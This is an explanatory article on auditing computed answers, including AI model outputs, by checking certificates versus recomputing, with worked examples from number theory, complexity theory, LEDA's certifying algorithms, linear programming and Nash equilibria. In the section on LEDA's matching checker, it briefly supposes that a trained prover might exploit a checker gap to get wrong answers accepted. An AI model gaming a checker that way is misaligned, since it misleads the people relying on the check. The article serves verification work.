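# Checking AI outputs by certificate or by recomputation

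## What is the difference between checking an answer and computing it?

Certificate checking and recomputation are two ways of auditing an answer that a computer has produced. In recomputation, the auditor works the answer out again with a procedure they trust and compares the results. In certificate checking, the answer comes with extra data, called a certificate (often a "witness"), and the auditor runs a short test on the question, answer and certificate together. The distinction comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute at all, and complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources computing takes. Both fields are decades older than large language models and other learned systems, but the distinction has a new use in auditing these systems. Nobody has a proof that a trained model's answers are right in general, so an auditor has to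 check each answer individually.

Suppose someone asks a language model for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both. The model outputs 18, along with the numbers 4 and −5. A checking program divides 252 by 18 to get 14, divides 198 by 18 to get 11, and confirms that 4·252 − 5·198 = 1008 − 990 = 18.

To prove that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, it is enough to check that 18 divides both numbers and that 4·252 − 5·198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4·252 and 5·198, so it divides their difference, 18, and cannot be larger than 18. The proof doesn't depend on how the model found its numbers, and it holds even if the model guessed them.

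Both parts of the check are necessary. If the model had output 9, both divisions would have come out whole, but no integers s and t could have made 252s + 198t equal 9, because that sum is always a multiple of 18. If it had output 36 with the numbers 8 and −10, the sum would have been right, but 198 is not divisible by 36. The certificate is not unique, since −7 and 9 work as well as 4 and −5.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) proves in three lines that, for any integers a and b, if g divides both and g = sa + tb for some integers s and t, then g is their greatest common divisor. Euclid's method finds g by repeated division, and with a little extra record-keeping it also gives s and t. It needs only four divisions for 252 and 198, so an auditor would save almost nothing here by asking for a certificate. The example is still useful for showing the logic, and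 researchers have since trained models to output s and t.

### The vocabulary

A *specification* is the formal statement of what counts as a correct answer. In the simplest case, it is a target function F that gives one correct answer y = F(x) for each question x. Many tasks allow several correct answers (two routes across a city can be equally short), so their specification is a relation R(x, y) that holds when y is a correct answer to x.

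Both F(x) = y and R(x, y) can be hard to test, so we look for a third relation, R(x, y, w), that a simple program can test, where w is the certificate. For example, to check that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, let x = (252, 198), y = 18 and w = (4, −5). Then R(x, y, w) is the condition that 18 divides both 252 and 198 and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The *prover* is the untrusted party that supplies y and w, here the model. The *verifier*, or checker, is the trusted procedure that reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects. A verifier has *soundness* if no certificate makes it accept a wrong answer, and *completeness* if every correct answer has some certificate that it accepts. For verifiers that use random numbers, soundness allows a small, stated probability of accepting a wrong answer. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* (Namjoshi and Zuck) treats soundness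 as essential and completeness as only desirable, and points out that a verifier that rejects everything is sound. Such a verifier is useless but does no harm, whereas an unsound one can accept wrong answers.

### What a search can find, given unlimited time

A set is *decidable* if some program halts on every input and correctly outputs whether the input belongs to the set. The even numbers and the primes are both decidable. A set is *semi-decidable* if some program halts on exactly the members and runs for ever on everything else. Someone waiting for that program to halt can't tell whether the input is outside the set or the program just needs more time. Tourlakis (2018) draws the two kinds of program side by side as machines in *Semi Recursiveness*.

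A set is semi-decidable exactly when its members have certificates that a program can check. If a program halts on exactly the members of a set, then the number of steps it takes on x is a certificate for x, since a verifier can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. Conversely, given a decidable test R(x, w) for certificates, a program can try w = 0, 1, 2, ... and halt when one passes.

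A claim that some object passes a check is *existential*, and a claim that every object passes is *universal*. When the check is decidable, logicians call these Σ1 and Π1 claims, respectively. Any object that passes is a certificate for the existential claim. A universal claim has no such obvious certificate, though a single object that fails refutes it. "This program halts" is existential because it means that the program has stopped after some number of steps, while "this program never halts" is a universal claim about all numbers of steps. Designing a certificate often means turning a universal claim into an existential one. For example, "no common divisor of 252 and 198 exceeds 18" is universal, but it follows from the existential claim "there are integers s and t with 252s + 198t = 18", for which the numbers 4 and −5 are a certificate.

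A function F is *total* if it has a value for every input, and its *graph* is the set of all correct pairs (x, F(x)). A total function is computable exactly when its graph is semi-decidable. For total functions, this theorem establishes exactly how much a prover adds to what an auditor could have found alone.

One direction is immediate. If a program computes F, then to test a pair (x, y) one computes F(x) and compares it with y.

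For the other direction, suppose the graph is semi-decidable. Then there is a decidable relation R(x, y, w) such that F(x) = y exactly when some w makes R(x, y, w) true. Code answers and certificates as whole numbers. To compute F(x), go through all pairs (y, w) in an order that reaches each of them eventually, for instance by the size of y + w:

(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), …

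The search tests R(x, y, w) on each pair (y, w) and outputs the y from the first pair that passes. It must end because F is total, so x has a correct answer, and by completeness that answer has a certificate, so the pair appears at some finite place in the list. By soundness, the y that the search outputs is F(x). The same search works for a relation R(x, y) with many correct answers, provided every x has at least one, although we can't tell in advance which one it will output.

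Logic notes from UCLA give a slightly more general version, for functions that may lack a value on some inputs, using the same search over pairs. For an audit, the total case is the relevant one. If a prover can certify every value of a total function, the verifier's owner can already compute the function without the prover. The prover only adds speed, but the search can be impractically slow without it. If the answer and certificate together run to 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ candidates, and a machine that tests a billion per second would need about forty trillion years to try them all.

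Sets are different. The standard example is the set K of programs that halt when given their own code as input. K is semi-decidable, with the number of steps a program takes to halt as the certificate, but it is not decidable. To prove this, Cook (2010) lists the computable functions of one variable as the rows of an infinite table. Row n holds the values of the function that program n computes, with gaps where the program never halts. Suppose some program decided K. We could then write a new program that takes x and checks whether program x halts on input x. If it does, the new program outputs that program's result plus one, and otherwise it outputs 0. The new program always halts, so it has a row without gaps, say row n. But then its value at position n would have to be one more than itself, which is impossible.

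This doesn't contradict the theorem about graphs. The function that outputs 1 for members of K and 0 for the rest is total, and a step count confirms any pair (x, 1) in its graph. But the pairs (x, 0) can't all have certificates, because then one could search for both kinds side by side and decide K. So no sound verifier has a certificate for every program that fails to halt. Some of these programs have easy proofs, such as one that consists of a single obvious endless loop, and a prover may find many harder proofs. Membership in K can therefore be checked from a certificate but not computed, whereas for a total function whose whole graph has certificates, checking and computing differ only in how much work they take.

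Namjoshi and Zuck conclude from the halting example that a certificate format can be worth having even when no algorithm can always fill it in. A heuristic that sometimes finds the step count still produces claims that anyone can check. However, a short certificate can take a long time to check. If a program halts after 10³⁰ steps, its certificate has only 31 digits, but a verifier that runs the program will not finish in any reasonable time.

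McConnell and colleagues use a related case to show why the function had to be total. The task is to output the result of a given program on an input on which it halts. A program can do this by running the given program on that input. But no program can always halt and return either the result, with evidence for it, or evidence that the given program doesn't halt on that input, because that would again amount to deciding a question like K.

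### What a search costs

Complexity theory makes a similar distinction based on limits on running time. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a verifier can check in polynomial time.

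Some of the numbers −7, −3, −2, 5 and 8 add up to zero. The certificate is −3, −2 and 5, which can be checked quickly by adding them. Finding them by brute force means trying up to 31 combinations. With a hundred numbers, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the certificate is still at most a hundred numbers long. There are faster methods than brute force, but no known method runs in polynomial time in general.

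Every question in P is also in NP, because the verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that NP is the larger class, meaning that some answers are much harder to find than to check. The definition of NP requires certificates only for yes answers. The obvious way to confirm that no combination adds up to zero is to try them all, and whether a short certificate could always replace that work is another open problem.

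Förster, Klesen and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI system with a heuristic that quickly outputs whether a network of points and lines contains a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed tour that visits each point exactly once. The heuristic occasionally outputs yes when there is no such tour, so a human operator has to filter out the false positives. If the system outputs only yes, the operator has to solve a problem for which no efficient method is known. They therefore propose that the system also draw the network so that the tour is easy to see. The operator then only has to follow the tour and check that every link in it exists.

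### Certifying algorithms

The idea of checking a result is very old. McConnell and colleagues trace it to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, which contains a partial check for multiplication. Checking results became a principle for writing software in good part because of one embarrassing bug.

In 1991 LEDA, a widely used library of programs for geometry and for graphs (networks of vertices joined by edges), gained a program to test whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. The algorithm was well known and had a published proof of correctness. Two years later a researcher sent LEDA's creators, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a graph that the program had declared non-planar, together with a planar drawing of it. They took some days to find the mistake, which was in the implementation. They concluded that a program answering such a question should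 output evidence that the user can easily check, along with its yes or no.

A program that tests whether a graph is planar can give evidence for either answer. If the graph is planar, the program outputs the cyclic order of the edges around each vertex. The checker uses this order to count the faces f, the regions into which a drawing would divide the paper. For a connected graph with n vertices and m edges, it accepts if n + f = m + 2, which is Euler's formula. If the graph is not planar, the program points to a part of it that, apart from extra vertices along the edges, is one of two small graphs known to be non-planar. Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every non-planar graph contains such a part. The user doesn't need to know the theorem, only to understand that a graph with a non-planar part cannot be planar.

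McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm *certifying* if it outputs a certificate with each answer, and they set three conditions. An accepted certificate must imply that the answer is correct, checking the certificate must be trivial, and the implication must have a simple proof. They admit that "trivial" and "simple" are matters of taste, but the sizes of LEDA's programs give some idea of what they mean. The planarity module has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. The module for maximum matching, which pairs off as many vertices as possible along the edges of a graph, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26.

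Sorting is a second example. A checker must test that the output is in increasing order and that it contains the same items as the input. If it tested only the order, it would accept 1, 2, 3, 4 as the sorted version of 7, 3, 9, 3. Namjoshi and Zuck note that, without help from the program, testing for the same items is essentially as hard as sorting. The program therefore also returns a permutation π as a certificate, which gives, for each place in the output, the place in the input that the item came from. For the output 3, 3, 7, 9, the certificate is 2, 4, 1, 3.

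The checker confirms that the output never decreases, that each output item equals the input item to which π points, and that π stays within the list and uses no place twice. Without the rule against repeats, a program could return 3, 3, 3, 3 with the certificate 2, 2, 4, 4. The number of steps in the check grows in proportion to the length of the list, while sorting by comparisons takes on the order of n log n steps, a difference of about a factor of twenty for a million items. The program can easily produce the certificate by starting with the list 1, 2, 3, … and repeating each of its swaps on that list. Because the check depends only on the specification of sorting, the same checker works for every sorting program, including a neural network.

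Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) report in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* that LEDA adopted certifying algorithms around 1995, and that by 2010 nobody had found an error in any of its graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use by companies and universities. This does not prove that certificates made LEDA more reliable, since it is the record of one library, with no comparison library developed the same way without them, and one of the three helped create LEDA. They also concede that a faulty checker could have missed an error. Still, the checkers ran on users' own inputs, while ordinary testing only works on inputs whose correct outputs are already known.

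In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) set out to prove LEDA's checkers correct with proof software, and found that the checker for maximum matching never tested whether the edges in the proposed matching belonged to the graph. The certificate for a matching is a labelling of the vertices, from which the checker computes an upper limit on the size of any matching. Suppose a graph has four vertices and no edges. If every vertex is labelled 2 and the proposed matching consists of two invented edges, the checker computes a limit of two and accepts the matching, although the true maximum is zero. LEDA's own matching program was not designed to return invented edges, so the gap could go unnoticed for years. A prover trained to get its answers accepted might exploit such a gap, since training may reward any answer that passes.

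The repair was feasible because the checker was small. Alkassar and colleagues proved a corrected version correct, using a C translation rather than LEDA's original C++ code. Members of the same circle also considered verifying the matching program itself and estimated that it would take several person-years, according to Abdulaziz and colleagues.

### What the auditor has to trust

An auditor who recomputes must trust the second procedure and its implementation. The second procedure should also be independent of the first, because rerunning LEDA's planarity program, for example, would have reproduced its wrong answers. The auditor also needs enough computing resources to do the whole computation. Where a question has several correct answers, a mismatch between the two results doesn't show that either is wrong, so the auditor still needs a way to test an answer against the specification.

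An auditor who checks a certificate can ignore the prover's code, its training and the machine it ran on. The auditor still has to trust the checker, the hardware and software it runs on, and the proof that an accepted certificate implies a correct answer. The checker must also read the original question. McConnell and colleagues warn that a program may alter its input, by accident or otherwise, and then certify an answer to a different question.

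Both kinds of audit depend on the specification, including its *precondition*, the part that states which inputs are legitimate. For example, binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. If it doesn't find the number, it can certify the absence with two neighbouring items, one smaller than the number and one larger. On the unsorted list 7, 2, 9, a search for 7 checks the 2, moves right, checks the 9, and reports that 7 is absent, with 2 and 9 as the certificate. The certificate passes although 7 is in the list, because it proves only that 7 is absent if the list is sorted. To check that the list is sorted, the auditor would have to read all of it, which binary search is designed to avoid.

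Acceptance guarantees only the answer that was checked. The same program may still be wrong on the next input. Rejection establishes even less, because the answer may be right and only the certificate faulty. An auditor who rejects the answer 18 because its certificate, the numbers 4 and −6, is faulty discards a correct result.

Checking a certificate can amount to recomputing the answer. McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program that handles every input, and for which someone has a formal proof of correctness, can be made certifying with only a constant-factor loss of speed. The certificate consists of the program's text, the proof, and a complete record of the run. This meets their definition of a certificate, though they acknowledge that the construction is artificial. To check the record, the verifier has to replay the run step by step, so the auditor is recomputing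 the answer, with an added proof that the procedure is correct. A certificate saves work only if it is much shorter than this record, and some answers have no certificate that short.

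## Which answers have short certificates, and which do not?

A certificate is *short* if its length and checking time are both polynomial, as the definition of NP requires. For functions with a single correct output per question, theorists know the exact condition under which every output has a short certificate. The condition involves NP and coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" answer has a short certificate.

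### What a certified output proves about its bits

Let F be a total function whose outputs are at most polynomially longer than its inputs, and suppose every correct output has a short certificate. Then for any position i, the question "is bit i of F(x) a 1?", with F(x) written in binary, is in both NP and coNP. Whether the bit is 1 or 0, F(x) and its certificate prove it, because the verifier can confirm that F(x) is the right output and then look at bit i. Soundness ensures that the verifier won't accept another output with a different bit there. For example, the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, or 10010 in binary, and the coefficients 4 and −5 certify all five bits, both the zeros and the ones.

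The converse also holds. If every bit question is in both classes, each bit of F(x) has a short certificate for its value, and together these certificates prove the whole output. Ivanashev (2025) gives the formal version, an older result, in *Low Sets and Closure Properties of Counting Function Classes*. The functions with short certificates for every output are exactly those that a polynomial-time program could compute if it could get answers in a single step to questions that are in both NP and coNP.

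Suppose that some output bit is *NP-hard*, meaning that a polynomial-time program can translate any question in NP into a question about that bit. The standard question in NP is satisfiability, which is whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some assignment of values. A satisfying assignment certifies a yes answer, but a no answer has no obvious certificate. If F had short certificates, we could translate an unsatisfiable formula into an input x, and the certificate for F(x) would prove that the bit is 0 and therefore that the formula is unsatisfiable. The same method would give a short certificate for every no answer to every question in NP, so NP and coNP would be equal.

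Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, a function with an NP-hard output bit can't have short certificates for all its outputs. Many individual outputs may still have them, perhaps including most of those that come up in practice. The argument also works for any other yes-or-no question that a fast program can answer from the output, such as whether a number exceeds 100.

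### A short tour and the shortest tour

Suppose a river has three towns on each bank. Any two towns on the same bank are 10 km apart, and any two on opposite banks are 30 km apart. A route planner outputs a round trip that visits the three towns on one bank, crosses, visits the other three and returns. The trip is 4·10 + 2·30 = 100 km long.

The claim "some round trip is at most 100 km long" is existential, and such a trip is its certificate. A verifier checks that the trip visits each of the six towns once and adds up the six distances. The claim "no round trip is shorter than 100 km" is universal, so it covers all 60 possible round trips. With twenty towns, it would cover about 6 × 10¹⁶.

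On this map the universal claim has a short proof. Every round trip has six legs of at least 10 km each. It must cross the river and come back, so at least two of those legs are 30 km long, and the whole trip is at least 100 km. On most maps the distances are less regular, and a few simple bounds leave a gap between the best known tour and the best proven minimum.

Exact solvers prove that a tour is the shortest by splitting the problem into cases. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) describes how Concorde, a leading solver for the traveling salesman problem, does this. Concorde starts with linear constraints that every tour satisfies. If the shortest solution to these is not a real tour (two separate loops, for example), it adds constraints called cutting planes, which exclude that solution but no real tour. If cutting planes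 aren't enough, it splits the problem into subproblems, and discards a subproblem once its lower bound exceeds the length of the best tour found so far. When no subproblem is left, the tree of cases and bounds proves that the best tour found is the shortest.

The branch-and-bound tree is a certificate, but it can be enormous. *Comb inequalities for typical Euclidean TSP instances* (2020) proves that, for the branch-and-bound methods it analyses, the tree has exponential size on typical instances with straight-line distances. *Using a Hamiltonian cycle problem algorithm to assist in solving difficult instances* (Ejov, Haythorpe and Rossomakhine, 2017) points out that an optimal tour may be fairly easy to find but difficult to confirm as optimal, and that most heuristics do not check for optimality.

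Partial certificates can be useful here. *Local elimination in the traveling salesman problem* (2023) gives checkable proofs that particular roads belong to no optimal tour. For three unsolved instances, each with 100,000 or more points, these proofs left fewer than 2.5 possible roads per point. With 100,000 points, that is fewer than 250,000 of about five billion roads. A certified lower bound is also useful even when it is below the tour's length. If the lower bound is 95 km, a 100 km tour is at most about 5% longer than necessary, and for many purposes the auditor needs no further proof.

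There is a general reason to doubt that every shortest tour has a short certificate. Any network of n points can be turned into a map on which linked points are 1 km apart and unlinked points are 2 km apart. The shortest round trip is n km long exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the closed tour along existing links that Förster and colleagues proposed to draw for a human operator. If every shortest tour had a short certificate, then the certificate for one longer than n km would be a short proof that the network has no Hamiltonian cycle. Since deciding whether a network has such a cycle is NP-hard, NP would then equal coNP.

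### Linear programming

Some optimisation problems do have short certificates for their best answers. The main example is linear programming, which maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Suppose a bakery makes x trays of bread and y trays of cake, for a profit of 3 and 5 per tray. The problem is to

maximise 3x + 5y, subject to x + y ≤ 4 (oven time), x + 3y ≤ 6 (labour), x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

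A model outputs x = 3 and y = 1, with a profit of 14. The certificate consists of two numbers, 2 and 1, one for each limit. Multiply the oven constraint by 2 and the labour constraint by 1, and add them:

2(x + y) + (x + 3y) = 3x + 5y ≤ 2·4 + 1·6 = 14.

The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than 14. The verifier only has to check that the model's plan obeys the constraints and that both calculations give 14, without comparing the plan with the infinitely many alternatives.

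Finding the multipliers is itself a linear program, called the *dual*. It looks for u and v that make the bound as tight as possible:

minimise 4u + 6v, subject to u + v ≥ 3, u + 3v ≥ 5, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0.

The check is sound because any u and v that satisfy these constraints give a valid upper limit on the profit. It is also complete because, by the strong duality theorem, whenever a linear program has an optimum, its dual has a solution with the same value. If a linear program has no solution, a similar combination of its constraints proves that. For example, x + y ≤ 4 and x + y ≥ 5 combine to give the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a short essay, suggests that a powerful computer might find an optimum that a phone could then verify.

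Duality doesn't settle the tour problem, because a tour can't use half a road. A smaller example with the same difficulty is to maximise x + y + z subject to x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1. If fractions are allowed, the best total is 1.5, with each variable equal to ½. If the variables must be whole numbers from 0 upwards, the best total is 1. Adding the three constraints and halving gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5, and because the total must be a whole number, we can round this bound down to 1. This rounding step is a simple cutting plane, but larger problems can need very many such steps, or a long case split.

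*The Time-Dependent Traveling Salesman Problem with Loose Time Windows* (2026) uses a linear program to certify that a tour r* is optimal when travel times depend on the time of day. A solution to the program is a weighted mix of routes that together cover every customer. Each route must finish sooner than r*, but it may visit a customer more than once. A better tour would count as such a mix on its own, so if the program has no solution, r* is optimal. If the program has a solution, r* may still be optimal, because the mix may not correspond to any real tour.

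### Primes and their factors

"n is prime" is a universal claim, since it means that no number from 2 to n − 1 divides n, and a single divisor in that range refutes it. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime also has a short certificate. His method uses a theorem of Lucas. Suppose that for some number a, aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, but a to the power (n − 1)/q does not for any prime q that divides n − 1. Then n is prime. These conditions ensure that the powers a, a², …, aⁿ⁻¹ leave n − 1 different remainders when divided by n, none of which shares a factor with n. The remainders must therefore be all the numbers from 1 to n − 1, so none of those numbers except 1 divides n.

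For n = 31, the certificate is a = 3 with the factorisation 30 = 2·3·5. The verifier computes that 3³⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 31, while 3¹⁵, 3¹⁰ and 3⁶ leave remainders 30, 25 and 16. So 31 is prime, provided that 2, 3 and 5 are prime.

The checker must also verify that the listed factors are prime. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could claim that 85 is prime, with a = 4 and the "prime factorisation" 84 = 6·14. The powers 4⁸⁴, 4¹⁴ and 4⁶ leave remainders 1, 16 and 16, so the test passes, although 85 = 5·17. Pratt's certificate therefore includes a certificate for each prime factor of n − 1, then for the factors in those certificates, and so on down to 2. The length of the whole certificate still grows only as about the square of the number of digits in n, and the time to check it with fast multiplication grows as roughly the cube.

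To produce the certificate, a prover has to factor n − 1, which can be much harder than testing whether n is prime. Before 2002, there were short certificates for both prime and composite numbers, but no known fast method for testing primality. That year, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a polynomial-time test, with a running time that grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of digits. An auditor can now skip the certificate and recompute the answer.

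Factoring is about the best case for an auditor checking by certificate, because the answer is easy to check and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers to find it. Each whole number above 1 has exactly one list of prime factors in increasing order, and a verifier confirms the list by testing each factor for primality and multiplying. The problem of computing any given bit of the list is therefore in both NP and coNP, so it can't be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of a product of two 1000-digit primes, where checking the factors takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible.

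### Proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable

Unsatisfiable formulas can have certificates too, but these aren't guaranteed to be short. Solvers usually take a formula as a list of clauses, each joining variables or their negations with "or". The *resolution* rule combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. It derives "a" from "a or b" and "a or not b", and "not a" from "not a or b" and "not a or not b". These two results resolve to the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The three steps prove that the four original clauses can't all be true, and a verifier can easily check each step.

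In 1985 Armin Haken proved that some formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs. His formulas encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons can sit in n holes with no two in the same hole. A person can see that this is impossible, but resolution has no efficient way to count. Extended resolution, which lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations, has proofs of polynomial length for the same formulas. So whether these formulas have short certificates depends on the certificate format.

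Unless NP equals coNP, every proof format with a polynomial-time checker lacks short proofs for some unsatisfiable formulas. For extended resolution, nobody has yet proved which formulas lack them.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem shows how large such certificates can become. The task is to divide the numbers from 1 to n into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible up to 7824 and impossible from 7825 onwards. Anyone can check a division for 7824 in a second, but the proof that none exists for 7825 took up almost 200 terabytes.

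They gave each number a true-or-false variable for the part it belongs to, and wrote two clauses for each triple to rule out putting all three numbers in the same part. A program then split the formula into a million cases, and a solver refuted each one. Splitting and solving took about 35,000 hours of processor time, spread over 800 cores for about two days. The proof was too large to share even after compression to 14 terabytes, so they published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records only how to split the cases. An auditor who starts from this file needs about 13,000 processor hours to regenerate the full proof and about 16,000 to check it, which is not much less than the original computation. The main benefit is that the auditor no longer has to trust the solver and its heuristics, only the proof checker and a 19-line program that writes the formula.

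Every way of dividing the numbers from 1 to 7824 into two parts, with no Pythagorean triple in either, puts 5180 and 5865 in one part and 625 and 7800 in the other. But 5180² + 5865² = 7825² and 625² + 7800² = 7825², so adding 7825 to either part would complete a triple. This short explanation can't replace the long proof, because showing that every such division separates these pairs takes a large case analysis of its own. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

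A more trustworthy checker can take more processor time than the search. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the computation and checked the result with a formally verified program. Solving took 508 processor days, converting the proof to a more detailed format took 871, and checking took 2,608, about five times as long as solving. The detailed proof filled 389 terabytes.

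Two networks are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Isomorphism is also easier to certify than non-isomorphism, because the relabelling itself is an easy certificate. For non-isomorphic pairs, *A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification* (Banković, Drecun and Marić, 2023) changes a standard algorithm so that it also outputs a proof. The algorithm searches for a standard form of each network, and the proof justifies the steps of the search. An independent checker confirms both forms, and if they differ, the networks are not isomorphic. Nobody knows a certificate format that guarantees short proofs of non-isomorphism, although a verifier can also confirm non-isomorphism by asking random questions.

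### Nash equilibria and total search problems

So far, the hard cases have been claims that something does not exist. Game theory has a problem whose answer always exists and is easy to check, but still seems hard to find.

Suppose two firms each choose technical standard A or B. If both choose A, the first firm earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both choose B, the first earns 1 and the second earns 2. If they choose differently, neither earns anything. A firm may also choose at random, with fixed probabilities. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

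A model outputs a solution in which the first firm chooses A with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Against the second firm's mix, the first firm expects 2 · 1/3 = 2/3 from A and 1 · 2/3 = 2/3 from B. Against the first firm's mix, the second expects 1 · 2/3 = 2/3 from A and 2 · 1/3 = 2/3 from B. Neither firm can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Other mixtures don't need testing, because their payoffs are averages of the ones already computed. If each player has n options, the check takes about 2n² multiplications and needs no certificate beyond the answer itself.

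John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. In *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, Roughgarden (2018) derives this from duality, because each player's best guaranteed payoff is the solution of a linear program and the two programs are duals. He reports that no known algorithm finds an exact equilibrium of a general two-player game in less than exponential time.

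Problems of this kind belong to the class TFNP, short for "total functional NP". *How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP* (2024) defines such a problem by a relation R(x, y) that a program can test in polynomial time. Every x is guaranteed to have at least one y of polynomial length that satisfies R, and the task is to find any such y. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in TFNP because every such game has at least one equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions of polynomial length. Factoring is also in TFNP.

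A game can have several equilibria that differ in any given bit, so the argument about output bits doesn't apply directly here. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou found a similar argument, which Roughgarden presents. If finding an equilibrium were NP-hard, one fast program would translate any formula into a game, and another would translate any equilibrium of that game back into a satisfying assignment, or into "no" if there is none. An unsatisfiable formula's game would have an equilibrium, because every game does, and that equilibrium would translate into "no". A verifier could check the equilibrium and repeat both translations, so the equilibrium would be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable, and NP would again equal coNP. The same reasoning covers every problem in TFNP.

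To measure the difficulty of such problems, Papadimitriou grouped them by the kind of argument that guarantees a solution. The class PPAD is based on following a line through a network of arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a known starting point has an arrow out but none in. The line from the start can't branch or loop back on itself, so it must end somewhere. The problem is to find that end, or an end of any other line. The network may have 2ⁿ points, too many to list, so two small circuits describe it by computing the next and previous point from any point's n-bit name. Checking a proposed end takes only a few runs of the circuits, but finding one by following the line from the start could take an exponential number of steps.

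A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it is in PPAD and a fast program can translate every other problem in the class into it. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players, allowing a tiny error because such equilibria may involve irrational numbers. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts how others soon extended the result to three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for the remaining case, two players. Roughgarden describes the proof's idea as building a game in which every equilibrium simulates the line-following circuits, gate by gate. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) calls the search for an equilibrium "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be", given that an equilibrium always exists.

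PPAD-completeness is evidence that a problem is hard, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody has shown that any PPAD problem needs more than polynomial time, and the same kind of translation can't derive this from P ≠ NP unless NP = coNP. Better evidence comes from cryptography, where sufficiently strong assumptions imply that PPAD is hard.

Total search problems are also connected to proofs of unsatisfiability. Every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula makes some clause false, so the problem of finding a false clause always has a solution. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026) observes that if a simple enough procedure (a decision tree) translates this problem into one already known to be total, the translation is itself a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

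### The best equilibrium, or the only one

The two firms' mixed equilibrium passes the check, but it gives each firm an expected payoff of only 2/3, and both would do better by agreeing on A or on B. The check confirms that the answer is an equilibrium but doesn't test whether it is a good one. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed that questions about good or multiple equilibria can be NP-hard even with two players, in work that *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2011) dates to 1989.

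Conitzer and Sandholm later proved most of these results and several new ones with a single construction in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002). They turn a formula with n variables into a two-player game. Each player can name a variable, a *literal* (a variable or its negation), a clause, or a default move f. If both play f, both get 0, and this is always an equilibrium. If the formula is satisfiable, each satisfying assignment gives another equilibrium, in which both players choose uniformly at random among the assignment's n true literals and both get 1.

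Letting players name a clause prevents assignments that violate a clause from being equilibria. Naming a clause gives a payoff of 2 if the opponent's literal is not in it, and 2 − n if it is. If the opponent's assignment satisfies the clause, the opponent picks one of its literals at least 1/n of the time, so naming the clause gives at most (2 − n)/n + 2(n − 1)/n = 1 on average, which is no improvement. If the assignment violates the clause, the opponent never picks one of its literals, so naming the clause gives 2 and a player would switch to it.

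The game has a second equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A prover can certify that another equilibrium exists by exhibiting one. Unless NP = coNP, there is in general no short certificate that an equilibrium is the only one, or that no equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff. An auditor who needs the best equilibrium faces the same difficulty as one who needs the shortest tour. Counting equilibria is at least as hard, because their number is the number of satisfying assignments plus one.

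The table below compares the main cases. "Polynomial" and "exponential" are relative to the length of the question unless noted otherwise, and the figures for finding an answer are for the worst case on ordinary computers.

| Output | Certificate | Cost of checking | Best known cost of finding the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | Two whole numbers s and t | Two divisions and one sum | Polynomial, by Euclid's method |
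| Optimum of a linear program | A solution of the dual | Polynomial: test the constraints and compare two totals | Polynomial |
| "n is prime" | Pratt's tree of primes | About the cube of the number of digits | About the sixth power of the number of digits, without a certificate |
| Prime factors of n | The factors themselves | Polynomial: test for primality and multiply | More than polynomial, less than exponential |
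| A tour of n towns, at most k km long | The tour | n additions | Exponential, about n²·2ⁿ steps |
| "This tour is the shortest" | No short one known in general; a tree of cases and bounds | Grows with the tree, which can be exponential | Exponential, about n²·2ⁿ steps |
| A satisfying assignment | The assignment | One pass through the formula | Exponential |
| "This formula is unsatisfiable" | A resolution or extended resolution proof | Polynomial in the length of the proof, which can be exponential | Exponential |
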